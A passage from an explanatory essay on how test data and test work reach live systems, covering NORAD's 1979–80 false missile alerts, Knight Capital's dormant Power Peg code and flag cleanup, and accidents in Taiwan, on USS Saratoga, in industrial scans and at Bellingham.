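Other officials sounded more certain about the cause. The State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter about the next set of false alarms, Brown blamed this one on "improper test procedures".

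Officers deliberately loaded a tape for a test. If Travaglini is right, the tape was a poor choice because its data had no test tag. But loading it should not have put anything on a live display, and the investigators could not establish how it did.

If nobody knows how the simulated data entered the live system, NORAD cannot rely on repairing a particular switch or cable, and the only safe course is to move testing to machines that have no connection to the live system. The popular story that a technician picked up the wrong tape leads to the wrong remedy, which is to label tapes more clearly and train technicians.

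### The separate test facility

NORAD eventually took that course. At first it only prohibited connecting the test computer without advance coordination, which left the connection available. It then built a test centre in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain, which Hart and Goldwater described as "electrically and physically separated" from it. Officials approved the requirement and the purchase in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the centre began limited operation on 29 September 1980.

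The test centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The centre was functionally equivalent to the 427M system, so engineers could test software there, and deliberately overload it, without affecting live warnings.

GAO concluded that the 1979 failure could have been prevented and that false alerts of this type should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested on the live system. It blamed the false alerts on faulty operating procedures and, for those of June 1980, on too few software checks on outgoing messages. It found no evidence that the government's rules for buying computers had caused the alerts. In testimony four years later, GAO spoke more bluntly of "lax test procedures" in 1979.

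GAO's forecast is reasonable for software tests, but it doesn't cover tests that begin at the sensors. *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describes two such tests that had already gone wrong in March 1980.

On 5 March, engineers were checking a new PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast. Two simulations ran successfully. During another, which began at 19:44 Greenwich time, the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. A minute later NORAD convened a missile display conference, the lowest of its three levels of emergency call. Staff recognised the error immediately, partly because the radar was not yet in service and nobody was supposed to rely on it.

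A radar computer routinely compares each new detection with the objects it is already tracking and decides which belong together. It then assembles a new record from several old ones, so a test marker can disappear at this step even if every simulated message has one. If the program that writes the new record doesn't copy the marker, the next machine receives a well-formed false detection with nothing to identify it as simulated.

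The next day, NORAD ran a simulation involving a warning satellite, SAC and the Pentagon. At 19:00 Greenwich time, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' memo attributes the error to the operator, but an accompanying memo from the Pentagon's head of research attributes it to Buckley, which had given Australia the wrong instruction. No forces reacted. The organisers had notified everyone 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in the command post and kept a telephone line open among the participants, so everyone involved soon learned of the mistake.

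Eight days later, Hartinger wrote that NORAD had established "stringent safeguards" against a repeat of November. The wide notice given before the 6 March test had worked well. It limited the consequences of a leak but did not prevent one. The test centre could not have replaced either exercise, because engineers can move a program to another building but have to use the real equipment to check a radar or the whole chain from a satellite to the Pentagon.

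### June 1980: a line check in the form of an attack

The false alarms of June 1980 began with a routine message sent to check the communication lines, not with a simulation. A single fault could turn that harmless message into an attack warning.

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater, GAO and Brown's memo all confirm the substance of this design, and they agree that a failed chip in the equipment that prepared the messages for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by one bit, so a single-bit fault would be enough to change one into the other.

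At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number jumped, to 200 according to Brown. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still told its bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution, to save the aircraft if the warning proved true. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles from another source, and six minutes later the Pentagon's screen began to show 200. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

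NORAD's staff could not see the false attack warnings that NORAD was sending out, because their own screens received data by a route that bypassed the bad chip.

A NORAD paper in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications* notes that in June different command centres received different indications at different times. In November, the false data entered near the start of the chain, so every centre saw the same attack, which was plausible because somebody had designed it as a realistic scenario. Comparing the centres' screens would have exposed the June error but not the November one, and only checking the sensors could expose both.

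To find the source of the fault, NORAD then returned its live computers to their 3 June configuration and waited for the error to recur. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had installed a software trap to catch a repetition, but the trap did not catch it in time. NORAD ran this test without isolating the suspect equipment from the bomber bases.

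Afterwards NORAD changed the line check to an ordinary communications test message that reported only the state of the line and had no field for a missile count. If the equipment sent a message containing a missile count, an alarm would sound in NORAD's command post. NORAD also added a display of everything it sent out, and a check code calculated from each message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed on the way.

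The check code would not have helped in November 1979, because it detects damaged messages and those on the tape were undamaged. A change in how the command posts used warnings would have helped in both cases. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive's collection records a similar order from the Joint Chiefs not to raise the readiness of forces unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

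This makes a false alarm less dangerous but slows the response if direct data are delayed or missing. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

### What the format has to do

Every message has to contain the test marker. People can learn that a test is under way from a label on the tape or an announcement at the start of the exercise, but a machine has only the message it receives. The system should also use that marker to generate any words that people see or hear, so that the words and the marker can't contradict each other as two phrases did in Hawaii's drill recording.

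A warning system should never treat a message as live just because it lacks a test marker. In Travaglini's account of 1979, untagged data counted as real and took priority over tagged data, so omitting the tag was enough to make test data look like an attack. It is safer for live messages to carry proof that they are live, such as a code that only the real sensors have the secret key to calculate. Messages from a test device without the key would then not pass as real, whichever line it was plugged into. A real warning with a damaged code would also fail the check, so a missile-warning system should display messages that fail as unverified rather than discard them.

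The marker also has to survive every step that combines messages. One rule is to mark a result as a test if any of its inputs was a test. Let *t* be 1 for a simulated detection and 0 for a real one. The marker on a result made from *n* detections is then:

*t*(result) = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

This would have caught the false match of 5 March. Applied to a whole warning display, though, it would be dangerous. If 200 real missiles and one simulated missile appeared together, the entire attack would carry the test marker. The live count should instead include only the real detections:

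*N*(live) = (1 − *t*₁) + (1 − *t*₂) + … + (1 − *t*ₙ)

In the example, the live display shows 200 targets and a separate exercise display can show 201. The matching program must never merge a simulated target with a real one, because the merged record would belong in neither count. A digital twin, which is a running model of a piece of equipment, needs the same separation if it can write back to the equipment.

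Older programs, like the alarm program at the pumping station, may drop the test marker and pass on the rest of the message. Giving tests a different message type that old programs can't read solves this. NORAD's new line check was safer for a similar reason, because it had no digit that could turn "no missiles" into an attack, as one wrong digit did under the old format.

All this makes test messages less like real ones, which limits what they can test. If the live display rejects anything marked as a test, engineers can't use marked messages to check whether it would show a real attack correctly. They need unmarked messages for that, and the safe place to send them is a copy of the system with no line to the command posts. NORAD could not get the money for such a copy before November 1979.

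## Knight Capital and the danger of dormant code

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because code that it had stopped using nine years earlier began sending orders to the stock market. Unlike NORAD's false alarms, which began with invented or corrupted data, Knight's losses began with genuine orders that its software mishandled. Knight's engineers had meant to delete the old code, but it remained on one of eight servers.

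Most of the reliable detail comes from the SEC's October 2013 order settling its case against Knight. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Parent and child orders

Knight's systems treated each incoming order to buy or sell shares as a parent order. Because one exchange might not have enough shares on offer at a good price, a routing program called SMARS could split the parent order into smaller child orders and send them to several exchanges and other trading venues. Sending the child orders was the actuation step, because Knight had made a real trade once somebody accepted one.

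Suppose a parent order is for 1,000 shares, and the router asks one exchange for 600 and another for 400. It gets all 600 but only 250 of the 400, so it has to send a new child order for the missing 150. The router must keep track of how many shares it has bought and stop when the total reaches 1,000.

### Nine years of changes

Knight stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where the router could still call it. While Power Peg was in use, a counting function added up the shares bought for each parent order and stopped the code once the order was complete.

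In 2005 Knight wanted the counting function for another application and moved it earlier in the router's sequence, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Nobody noticed, because nobody was using Power Peg and Knight did not retest it after the move. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account based partly on conversations with insiders, adds that the tests for Power Peg began to fail during this work and that engineers deleted them. If so, Knight's tests had detected the fault seven years before it caused any damage.

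In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange prepared to open a programme offering better prices to small investors. Knight wrote new router code for it to replace Power Peg. The router recognised orders for the programme by a flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which code runs. Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg because, according to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the order format had no room for another. A "yes" therefore marked an order for the new programme on servers with the new code, but still activated Power Peg on any server without it.

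Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician did not copy it to one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work, and nobody did. According to the insiders' account, the new orders passed a trial on one live server, which had the new code. A trial on a single server chosen at random would miss the fault seven times out of eight.

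### Why the router kept buying

Suppose a customer orders 100 shares, the router buys them in child orders of 50, and the order reaches the eighth server with its flag set to "yes". If *Q* is the size of the parent order and *F* is the number of shares counted so far, the code should stop when:

*F* ≥ *Q*

The table compares Power Peg as Knight originally used it with Power Peg in 2012.

| Child orders filled | Shares actually bought | *F* with the counter connected | *F* in 2012 |
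|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100, so it stops | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | | 0 |
| 100 | 5,000 | | 0 |

In 2012 the condition became 0 ≥ 100, which is never true, so the server kept buying. The constant zero is a simplification, since the SEC found only that the server sent child orders without regard to how many shares Knight had already bought. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

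With a working counter, the old code would have bought 100 shares and stopped. The customer might have missed the programme's better price, but Knight would not have bought millions of unwanted shares. Power Peg had become far more dangerous while unused, because engineers kept changing the software around it and had no reason to check how their changes affected it.

### Forty-five minutes

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when early-trading orders for the new programme caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who did read one would also have needed to recognise the name Power Peg, a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier.

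In about 45 minutes after the market opened, the defective code turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second and 19,000 for each parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

The trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

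Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed in under a second if it grew evenly. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

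Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading. They looked through eight sets of software before finding it, according to two people quoted in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because those servers reverted to the old code, which still contained Power Peg, while orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes".

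Engineers often return to the previous version of a program when a new one misbehaves. At Knight, the previous version was safe only while no orders used the flag, and engineers restored it without stopping those orders. The faulty code now received all of them, instead of an eighth, assuming they had been spread evenly. Switching off the flag first would have prevented this, but only someone who already knew the flag had two meanings would have thought to do it.

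Knight first put the loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million. Wagner reported that it also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. Investors rescued the firm with about $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival, Getco, the following July. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) incorrectly states that the firm went bankrupt.

### Was Power Peg a test program?

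Many retellings, including lecture slides for the university course CITS5501, describe Power Peg as a program that deliberately bought high and sold low and was meant only for testing. If this were right, Knight would be a clear case of test software running in a live market.

The SEC's order doesn't support the claim that Power Peg was test code. It describes Power Peg only as a discontinued function of the order router, and the function's counter tracked shares bought for parent orders, which real trading requires.

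The test-program story probably goes back to Nanex, a market technology firm. The International Business Times reported its theory the week after the accident. Nanex saw that Knight had repeatedly bought at the higher asking price and almost immediately sold at the lower bid price. Knight did this about 40 times a second in shares of the energy company Exelon, losing about 15 cents on each pair of trades. No trader would do this on purpose, so Nanex concluded that Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its trading programs.

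That was a reasonable guess from trading records alone, but a faulty server could also have produced much the same pattern if it held one order to buy a stock and another to sell it, could finish neither, and kept buying and selling at a loss. By mid-August, two unnamed people had told Bloomberg that a dormant old program had been "inadvertently reactivated", according to IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu*. The SEC later confirmed this in substance.

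*The Knight Capital Disaster* describes Power Peg as an order type for traders who set prices by hand. Whenever somebody filled the order, the router renewed it at the same price, up to a very large total. This would explain both the name and the code's tendency to keep sending orders. The account isn't fully reliable, since it gives Knight ten servers instead of eight, but it agrees with the SEC that Power Peg was for real trading. On the available evidence, the August 2012 failure was caused by dormant code running live rather than by a test leaking into live trading.

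Knight did leak test data into live trading ten months earlier, in an incident that has received much less attention. In October 2011 the firm used test data in a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the data and generated automatic price quotes from it, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to the rehearsal checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that system instead of asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

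### Can a regulator's order explain an accident?

John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, warned colleagues not to read the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he argued that the SEC had done a regulator's job by comparing Knight's conduct with a rule. Explaining the accident would require finding out why each decision made sense to the people who made it. A list of things they failed to do can't show this, because the omissions stand out only to someone who knows the outcome.

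Allspaw asked readers whether they would have thought Knight just as careless if it had lost $1,000. He also doubted the legal test of whether controls were "reasonably designed". Knight presumably thought its controls were reasonable, and until the accident it had little reason to think otherwise.

He listed questions that the order leaves open. Why was the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code? Had staff received similar emails before, and did they trust them? Why did removing the new code seem like a promising repair?

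According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the technician missed one server because it was down for maintenance that day, and the script the technician used skipped any server it could not reach but still reported success. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) also attributes the missed server to a script that failed silently. The SEC's order doesn't mention a script, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

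If there was such a script, it weakens one of the SEC's main claims, that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. A second technician who reread the script's report would have seen the same false success. The check would have worked only if that person had looked at which version each server was running.

Allspaw's objection applies much more to claims about people than to claims about software. With the same code and the same orders, the eighth server would fail again in the same way, whatever anybody at Knight was thinking. The accident depended on four conditions: Power Peg was still installed, its counter was disconnected, its flag had a new use, and one server lacked the new code. Despite the objection, we can say that changing any one of them would have prevented the runaway trading.

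The SEC's claims about missed chances need qualifying. A retest in 2005 would almost certainly have found the fault, since anybody who sent one small order through Power Peg would have seen that it did not stop, but that doesn't explain why nobody ran the test. The emails offered a chance to catch the problem, because the faulty installation caused them. But whether staff would have acted on them depends on how many harmless messages they received every morning, which the order doesn't give. Removing the new code spread the fault, but Allspaw was right that most engineers would try going back to the last working version.

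Richard Cook, a safety researcher whom Allspaw had quoted, replied that no investigation can escape hindsight. He wrote that investigators choose causes they think somebody can change, which is why reports on air crashes never blame gravity. His point also applies to the four conditions at Knight, because nothing in the facts makes one of them the real cause.

*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a finance blog post on jrvarma.in, ranks the failure to retest in 2005 as the most serious and the lack of a review in 2012 as probably the least. This is a fair judgment of blame, since missing one server is an ordinary slip, but it may be the wrong order of priorities for prevention. Comparing eight servers is quick, while retesting every unused function after every change could take a great deal of work.

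The post also rejects the SEC's complaint that the router lacked its own controls, on the ground that a program shouldn't have to repeat checks made by earlier programs. In a comment on Allspaw's essay, a reader signing as JC defended the rule requiring controls at the point where orders leave for the market. JC is more convincing. All 212 parent orders were genuine and would have passed any earlier check, because the error began inside the router. Only a comparison of the router's input with its output, or a limit enforced outside the software, could have caught it.

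### Dead code and deactivated code

Programmers often use "dead code" for anything that a system no longer needs. The aviation industry uses the term more strictly, because aircraft software often contains functions that a particular aircraft doesn't use. Its main software standard, DO-178C, published in 2011, defines dead code as code that was left in the program by a development error, serves no requirement and cannot run in any operating configuration. Developers are expected to remove it.

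Deactivated code traces back to a requirement, and its developers have switched it off by design. If they don't intend it to run in any current configuration, they have to show, by analysis and testing, that they have blocked, isolated or eliminated every way it could start by accident. Other deactivated code runs only in certain approved configurations, such as an option for one aircraft model, and developers have to test it in those configurations.

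Power Peg fits best into DO-178C's wider category of extraneous code, which covers all code without a requirement behind it. One of the standard's examples is old code that developers kept by mistake after removing its requirements and tests. Power Peg was not dead code in the standard's sense, because it could run, and Knight had not properly deactivated it either. DO-178C doesn't apply to stockbrokers, but under it Knight would have had to either delete Power Peg in 2003 or keep it and prove that nothing could start it.

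Knight seems to have done only part of this. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, it moved its users off Power Peg and changed the programs that sent orders so that they would not request it. The router would still run Power Peg if it received the flag, so the code stayed inactive only until Knight reused that flag. A scheduled job left behind by a preview of an AI-generated plan would be dangerous for the same reason, because it needs only its trigger to run.

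The leftover code on Phobos 1, a Soviet space probe, does appear to have come from testing. The Soviet Union launched the probe towards Mars on 7 July 1988 to study the moon Phobos. At the end of August, controllers sent it a software update with a one-character error. According to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*, the error switched off the system that kept the probe pointing in the right direction, which engineers would do only during tests on the ground. The probe could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down. Controllers found out only on 2 September, when it missed a scheduled contact.

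According to the usual fuller account, the mistyped command started a ground-test routine that engineers would normally have removed before launch. The routine was stored in permanent memory chips, so removing it would have meant replacing the computer, and there was no time to do that. Controllers also skipped an automatic check of the command because the machine that performed it was broken.

The outline is well supported. NASA's *Phobos 1* attributes the loss to a faulty command sequence sent from Earth. Soviet scientists already believed in September 1988 that one of them had made a mistake in a routine manoeuvre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The story of the leftover routine is plausible and fits what the probe did, but neither source mentions it.

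If the account is right, the engineers knew about the routine and kept it on purpose. Under DO-178C they would have had to show that no command, even a mistyped one, could start it by accident. The Space Review mentions that the probe's operating system lacked suitable safeguards, which suggests that they could not have shown this.

### Finding and removing unused code

Modern software companies routinely create the conditions for such accidents by using flags to turn features on and off without installing a new version. A company may turn on a feature for 1% of its customers and then for everyone, or keep a flag as a kill switch for emergencies. Once every customer has the new feature, the flag is stale and the old code behind it has no purpose, but that code will still run if somebody changes the setting.

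*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had over 56,000 feature flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026. That is only about 3%, but DoorDash creates roughly 2,300 new flags every month. Power Peg's flag lasted at least nine years, and the paper cites an earlier finding that about a quarter of flags in open-source projects survive for more than eight.

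The number of stale flags depends on how "stale" is defined. DoorDash treats a flag as stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, and nobody has archived it or listed it as an exception. The exceptions are necessary because kill switches are supposed to go unchanged for years. By these criteria, Power Peg's flag would have counted as stale within months of Power Peg's retirement in 2003.

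Finding stale flags is easier than removing them. DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove each one, so its backlog would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours. The name of a flag, the request for its value and the code that depends on it are usually in different files, and even a simple removal can involve 3 to 20 files. Uber's tool Piranha, which simplifies code using fixed rules, has generated removals for 1,381 stale flags, but it could not follow the links between DoorDash's files.

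DoorDash therefore gave the work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent first looks up the flag's value in the live system, because the code may default to "off" even though the feature has been on for months. A tool that read only the code would then delete a feature that customers were using. After an engineer confirms the value, another agent edits the code and runs the tests. Each editing agent works in its own copy of the files, because in early experiments several agents changed the same files at once and corrupted each other's work.

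The engineers accepted 31 of the agent's 50 removals without changes and another 14 after small revisions. The removals cost $4.79 and took under 14 minutes on average. The remaining five needed substantial help from an engineer. In those five, the agent had removed most of the unused code but missed one or two links in a long chain of files. A missed link can leave a little dormant code behind, so a company still has to check that a removal is complete.

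Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs caused by any of the 50 removals. This is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean roughly 100 faulty removals across DoorDash's backlog. The risks of removing dormant code may outweigh the benefit if nothing can start that code. The jrvarma.in post recommends another option, which is to keep the old code in the source files but exclude it from the program that the company installs, so that engineers can still read it but no server can run it.

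Neither method would have been enough at Knight, where engineers had already removed Power Peg from the new version. The eighth server was still running the old version, and the repair then restored that version on the other seven. A company has to confirm that the code is gone from every machine, for example by having each one report a checksum of its installed program. It also has to keep later repairs from restoring the old version.

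The safest sequence is to delete the old code in one release, confirm that every server has that release, and only then add the new feature, using a flag that has never had another meaning. The old program should also reject any flag it doesn't recognise. With these precautions, a server that missed the update would have rejected orders for the new programme instead of starting Power Peg, and Knight could have safely gone back to the old version. This sequence takes longer than a single release, and Knight had 29 days between the approval of the exchange's programme and its opening. If the insiders are right, its order format also had no unused flag left.

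## Test work that reaches operational equipment and data

In other incidents, live equipment has correctly carried out commands given only as part of a rehearsal or a repair to a copy, whereas Knight's router mishandled genuine orders. Whether a command from a rehearsal or repair takes effect can depend on a switch on a weapons console, a network cable or an access key left in a file.

### A rehearsal with a live missile

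At about 8:15 on the morning of 1 July 2016, a petty officer on the Taiwanese patrol ship Chin Chiang launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, while practising for the ship's yearly combat assessment. The ship was in port at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung, waiting for examiners to come aboard. The missile hit a Taiwanese fishing boat near the Penghu Islands, killing the captain and injuring three others.

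That day an anonymous defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that the operator had broken procedure by switching from simulation mode to combat mode. Later findings don't support this. The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, held 83 interview sessions. Its *調查報告* (investigation report) says the console was already in combat mode when the petty officer's supervisor told him to enter two simulated targets and keep the system ready. According to Central News Agency (2016), the ministry's own investigators found that the supervisor had set combat mode for two of the missiles.

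The ship had another protection besides the mode setting. The console could send a launch order to a missile only through a removable connector, and the navy's rules allowed connectors on live missiles only when the crew meant to fire them or an officer was supervising a test in test mode. For the assessment, the crew had fitted electronic simulators at positions 1 and 2 to receive the launch orders. Positions 3 and 4 held live missiles with no simulators, but the crew put connectors on all four positions.

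They had a chance to correct this when the console's display failed and the supervisor had the connectors removed. A sailor left them in the radar room, where the petty officer found them and put all four back with no officer present. After the crew had replaced the display and tested the system, the supervisor went to report the repair and get a drink of water, leaving the petty officer, who had slept for about four hours, alone at the console. He practised the launch procedure and chose an option that fires two missiles timed to arrive together. The system automatically selected positions 1 and 3, and the live missile at position 3 launched.

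Four positions make six possible pairs, and only the pair of positions 1 and 2 had no live missile. The simulators therefore gave very little protection once the live missiles also had connectors.

In the official accounts, the petty officer was rehearsing and did not mean to launch anything, but they do not establish which mode he thought the console was in. If he thought it was in training mode, he made a mode error, as the Ontario officer did with the Pickering alert. He may instead have known it was in combat mode and relied on the simulators. In *MND explains cause of missile incident*, Chen reported a third version from the navy's chief of staff, who said the petty officer had hit the launch button by accident while going through the procedure.

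The connectors were on live missiles partly because the examiners' scoring sheet had changed. Until 2013 it specified simulators and training mode for the equipment check. A revision that took effect in 2014 dropped both requirements, and later versions required only that the system and its accessories, including the simulators, transmit normally. The supervisor believed that a ship had to connect its live missiles to show that it was fully ready. Most of the 12 ships in the class drew two connectors for an assessment, but two ships drew four or five. A weapons officer told the Control Yuan that examiners had never objected. The navy had also gone nearly six years without writing a drill manual for this missile on this class of ship. It issued one within four weeks of the accident, and the manual prohibited crews from using connectors without simulators.

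A court sentenced the petty officer to 18 months in prison and his supervisor to two years, Liberty Times Net reported. The Control Yuan also looked further up the chain of command and impeached nine people, including three from the centre whose examiners had let the practice pass, according to its official gazette, *監察院公報*.

Setting the console to training mode should have prevented the launch, and leaving the connectors off the live missiles would have too. Leaving them off was the better protection because it did not depend on the console's settings, and anyone on deck could see whether the connectors were in place. The rules also required a second person at the console, but this would have been less certain to help because the obvious candidate was the supervisor, who also thought the live missiles should be connected.

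### The order to "arm and tune"

Unlike the petty officer in Taiwan, who knew he was rehearsing, the men who fired the missiles from the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga in 1992 believed they were attacking an enemy and had armed the launcher to do so.

The US Naval Safety Command summarised the findings of the navy's court of inquiry. Saratoga was taking part in a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. On the evening of 1 October, an officer in its combat centre arranged a simulated missile attack on three ships that were playing the enemy about three miles away. He gave little notice and did not make sure everyone involved had been briefed.

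Shortly after 23:30, a supervisor woke two sailors who were sleeping beside the missile launcher. One of them at first thought it was an exercise, although they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. In the combat centre, a console operator took up the post for passing orders to the launcher. Nobody told him about the drill, and he had no headset for about five minutes.

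At 23:53 this operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, and the tactical action officer directing the engagement granted it. Neither that officer nor the weapons coordinator understood the phrase, but the launcher crew had learned that officers used it only when they intended to fire. When one of the crew asked the console operator whether this was the real thing, the operator said yes without checking with the officers. A sailor then set the launcher's switches to "arm" and its safety plugs to "operate" as he heard jets preparing to take off.

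Just after 00:04 the crew fired two Sea Sparrow missiles. When the console operator reported the launch, the reply was "it's all an exercise". Seventeen seconds after the launch, the missiles hit the bridge of the Turkish ship Muavenet, killing five people, including the ship's commanding officer, and seriously injuring 13.

The court of inquiry found that the sailor who pressed the button had made no error. He was right about the launcher's state and was following what he took to be a real order. The officers in the combat centre thought the launcher would stay safe because the attack was simulated, but they had just given permission to arm it. The drill message in Hawaii contained contradictory labels, whereas the officers on Saratoga never used the word "exercise" or "simulated" in their instructions to the console operator.

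The launcher crew asked the right question, but they could put it only to the console operator, who knew no more than they did. The crew and the officers used separate circuits and could not hear each other. If the operator had passed the question on at any time in the 15 minutes before the launch, an officer would almost certainly have stopped the drill.

The court recommended that crews repeat orders back to the sender. This catches misheard words, but on Saratoga "arm and tune" was heard correctly and meant different things to the sender and the receiver. The court also recommended a separate checklist for drills without firing, which addresses the cause more directly. Saratoga had no such checklist and no set procedure for verifying how its weapons were configured before a simulated attack. Anyone working through a checklist would have had to look at the launcher's switches.

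The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992) reported that the navy would remove components needed for firing from Sea Sparrow systems while the inquiry was under way. Commanders could keep the system working on ships that needed it for self-defence, because removing the components also prevented deliberate firing.

### Scans that moved machinery

The missiles at Kaohsiung and on Saratoga launched after their crews gave a proper firing command. Industrial equipment has also moved or stopped when testers had sent it no command.

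Security testers often start by listing the devices on a network with a ping sweep, in which a program sends a short message to every address in a range and records which addresses reply. Office computers handle these messages without trouble. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes what happened when testers ran ping sweeps on networks that control machinery.

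During one sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller had been in standby swung about 180 degrees. A person was in the room but happened to be out of its reach. Another sweep, meant only to make an inventory, froze a system that controlled production in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

Duggan's third example was a penetration test rather than a routine scan. A gas utility had hired consultants to try to break into its office network to find weaknesses. They strayed into a part of the network that was directly connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. That part of the network was outside the scope of the test, but nothing on the network kept the consultants out.

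Duggan gave no dates or places for these cases, so they are hard to check, but his explanation of the general danger is plausible. Control equipment stays in service much longer than office computers, and its slow processors and networks are easy to overload. Its network software may also handle the usual messages but fail on an unexpected one.

Letting testers read from a live system but not write to it is therefore less safe than it seems. If the pumping station's office computer used its read-only password to request the depth a thousand times a second, an old controller might still freeze and leave the pumps off. The robotic arm also shows that a standby setting may suppress only the commands its designers expected.

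Duggan recommended finding devices by reading the records kept by network equipment, following the cables, or listening to traffic without sending any. Listening takes longer and can miss a device that happens to be silent. If testers need an active scan, they should run it on a duplicate system. During any assessment of the live system, its operators should know about the work and be ready to take manual control.

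### Bellingham: development on the live system

On 10 June 1999 a gasoline pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and released about 237,000 gallons into a creek that runs through a park. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board gave a probable cause with five parts in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). A construction company had damaged the pipe in 1994. The pipeline's owner, Olympic, had misjudged inspection results and never dug up the damaged section. Olympic had not properly tested the safety devices at a new terminal, and had not corrected the conditions that repeatedly made a valve there close unintentionally. Finally, its staff did database development on the control system while it was running the pipeline.

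Olympic had two identical control computers, a primary and a backup. Shortly before 3 p.m., a pipeline controller temporarily assigned to look after the computers created new database records on the primary to hold pump vibration measurements. He had received no formal training on the control software. At about 3:10, the primary began logging database errors.

Meanwhile another controller was switching a delivery of gasoline from one customer to another, which normally raises the pressure in the pipe. At 3:18 he tried to start an additional pump to relieve the pressure, but the system failed to carry out the command. The valve at the new terminal then closed by itself. The pressure upstream of the valve rose from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch in about a minute, and at about 3:28 the pipe burst.

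Olympic could not simply switch to the backup because the system automatically copied database changes from the primary, including the new records. The administrator tried to delete them from the backup before bringing it into service, but the backup never worked fully. A supervisor later removed the records from the primary. By then they contained a typing error, which the administrator said had not been there when he created them.

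The NTSB concluded that if the computers had kept responding, the controller could probably have prevented the rise in pressure that burst the pipe. It also found that adequate testing of the database changes might have revealed errors before they affected the pipeline. The controller declined to speak to investigators because of a criminal inquiry, so there is some doubt about what he would have done.

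The administrator was deliberately doing the database work on the live computer, whose designers had allowed people to add records while it was running. Bellingham is therefore a case of development on a live system, where Olympic had put no barrier between testing and live operation. Olympic needed a separate computer for trying out changes, and a warning banner or a better test mode would not have helped.

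The backup computer might have served as a test system if Olympic had first stopped the automatic copying and disconnected the computer from the pipeline, but Olympic would then have had no backup ready during the work. A third computer would have avoided this problem.

### When a staging system can reach production

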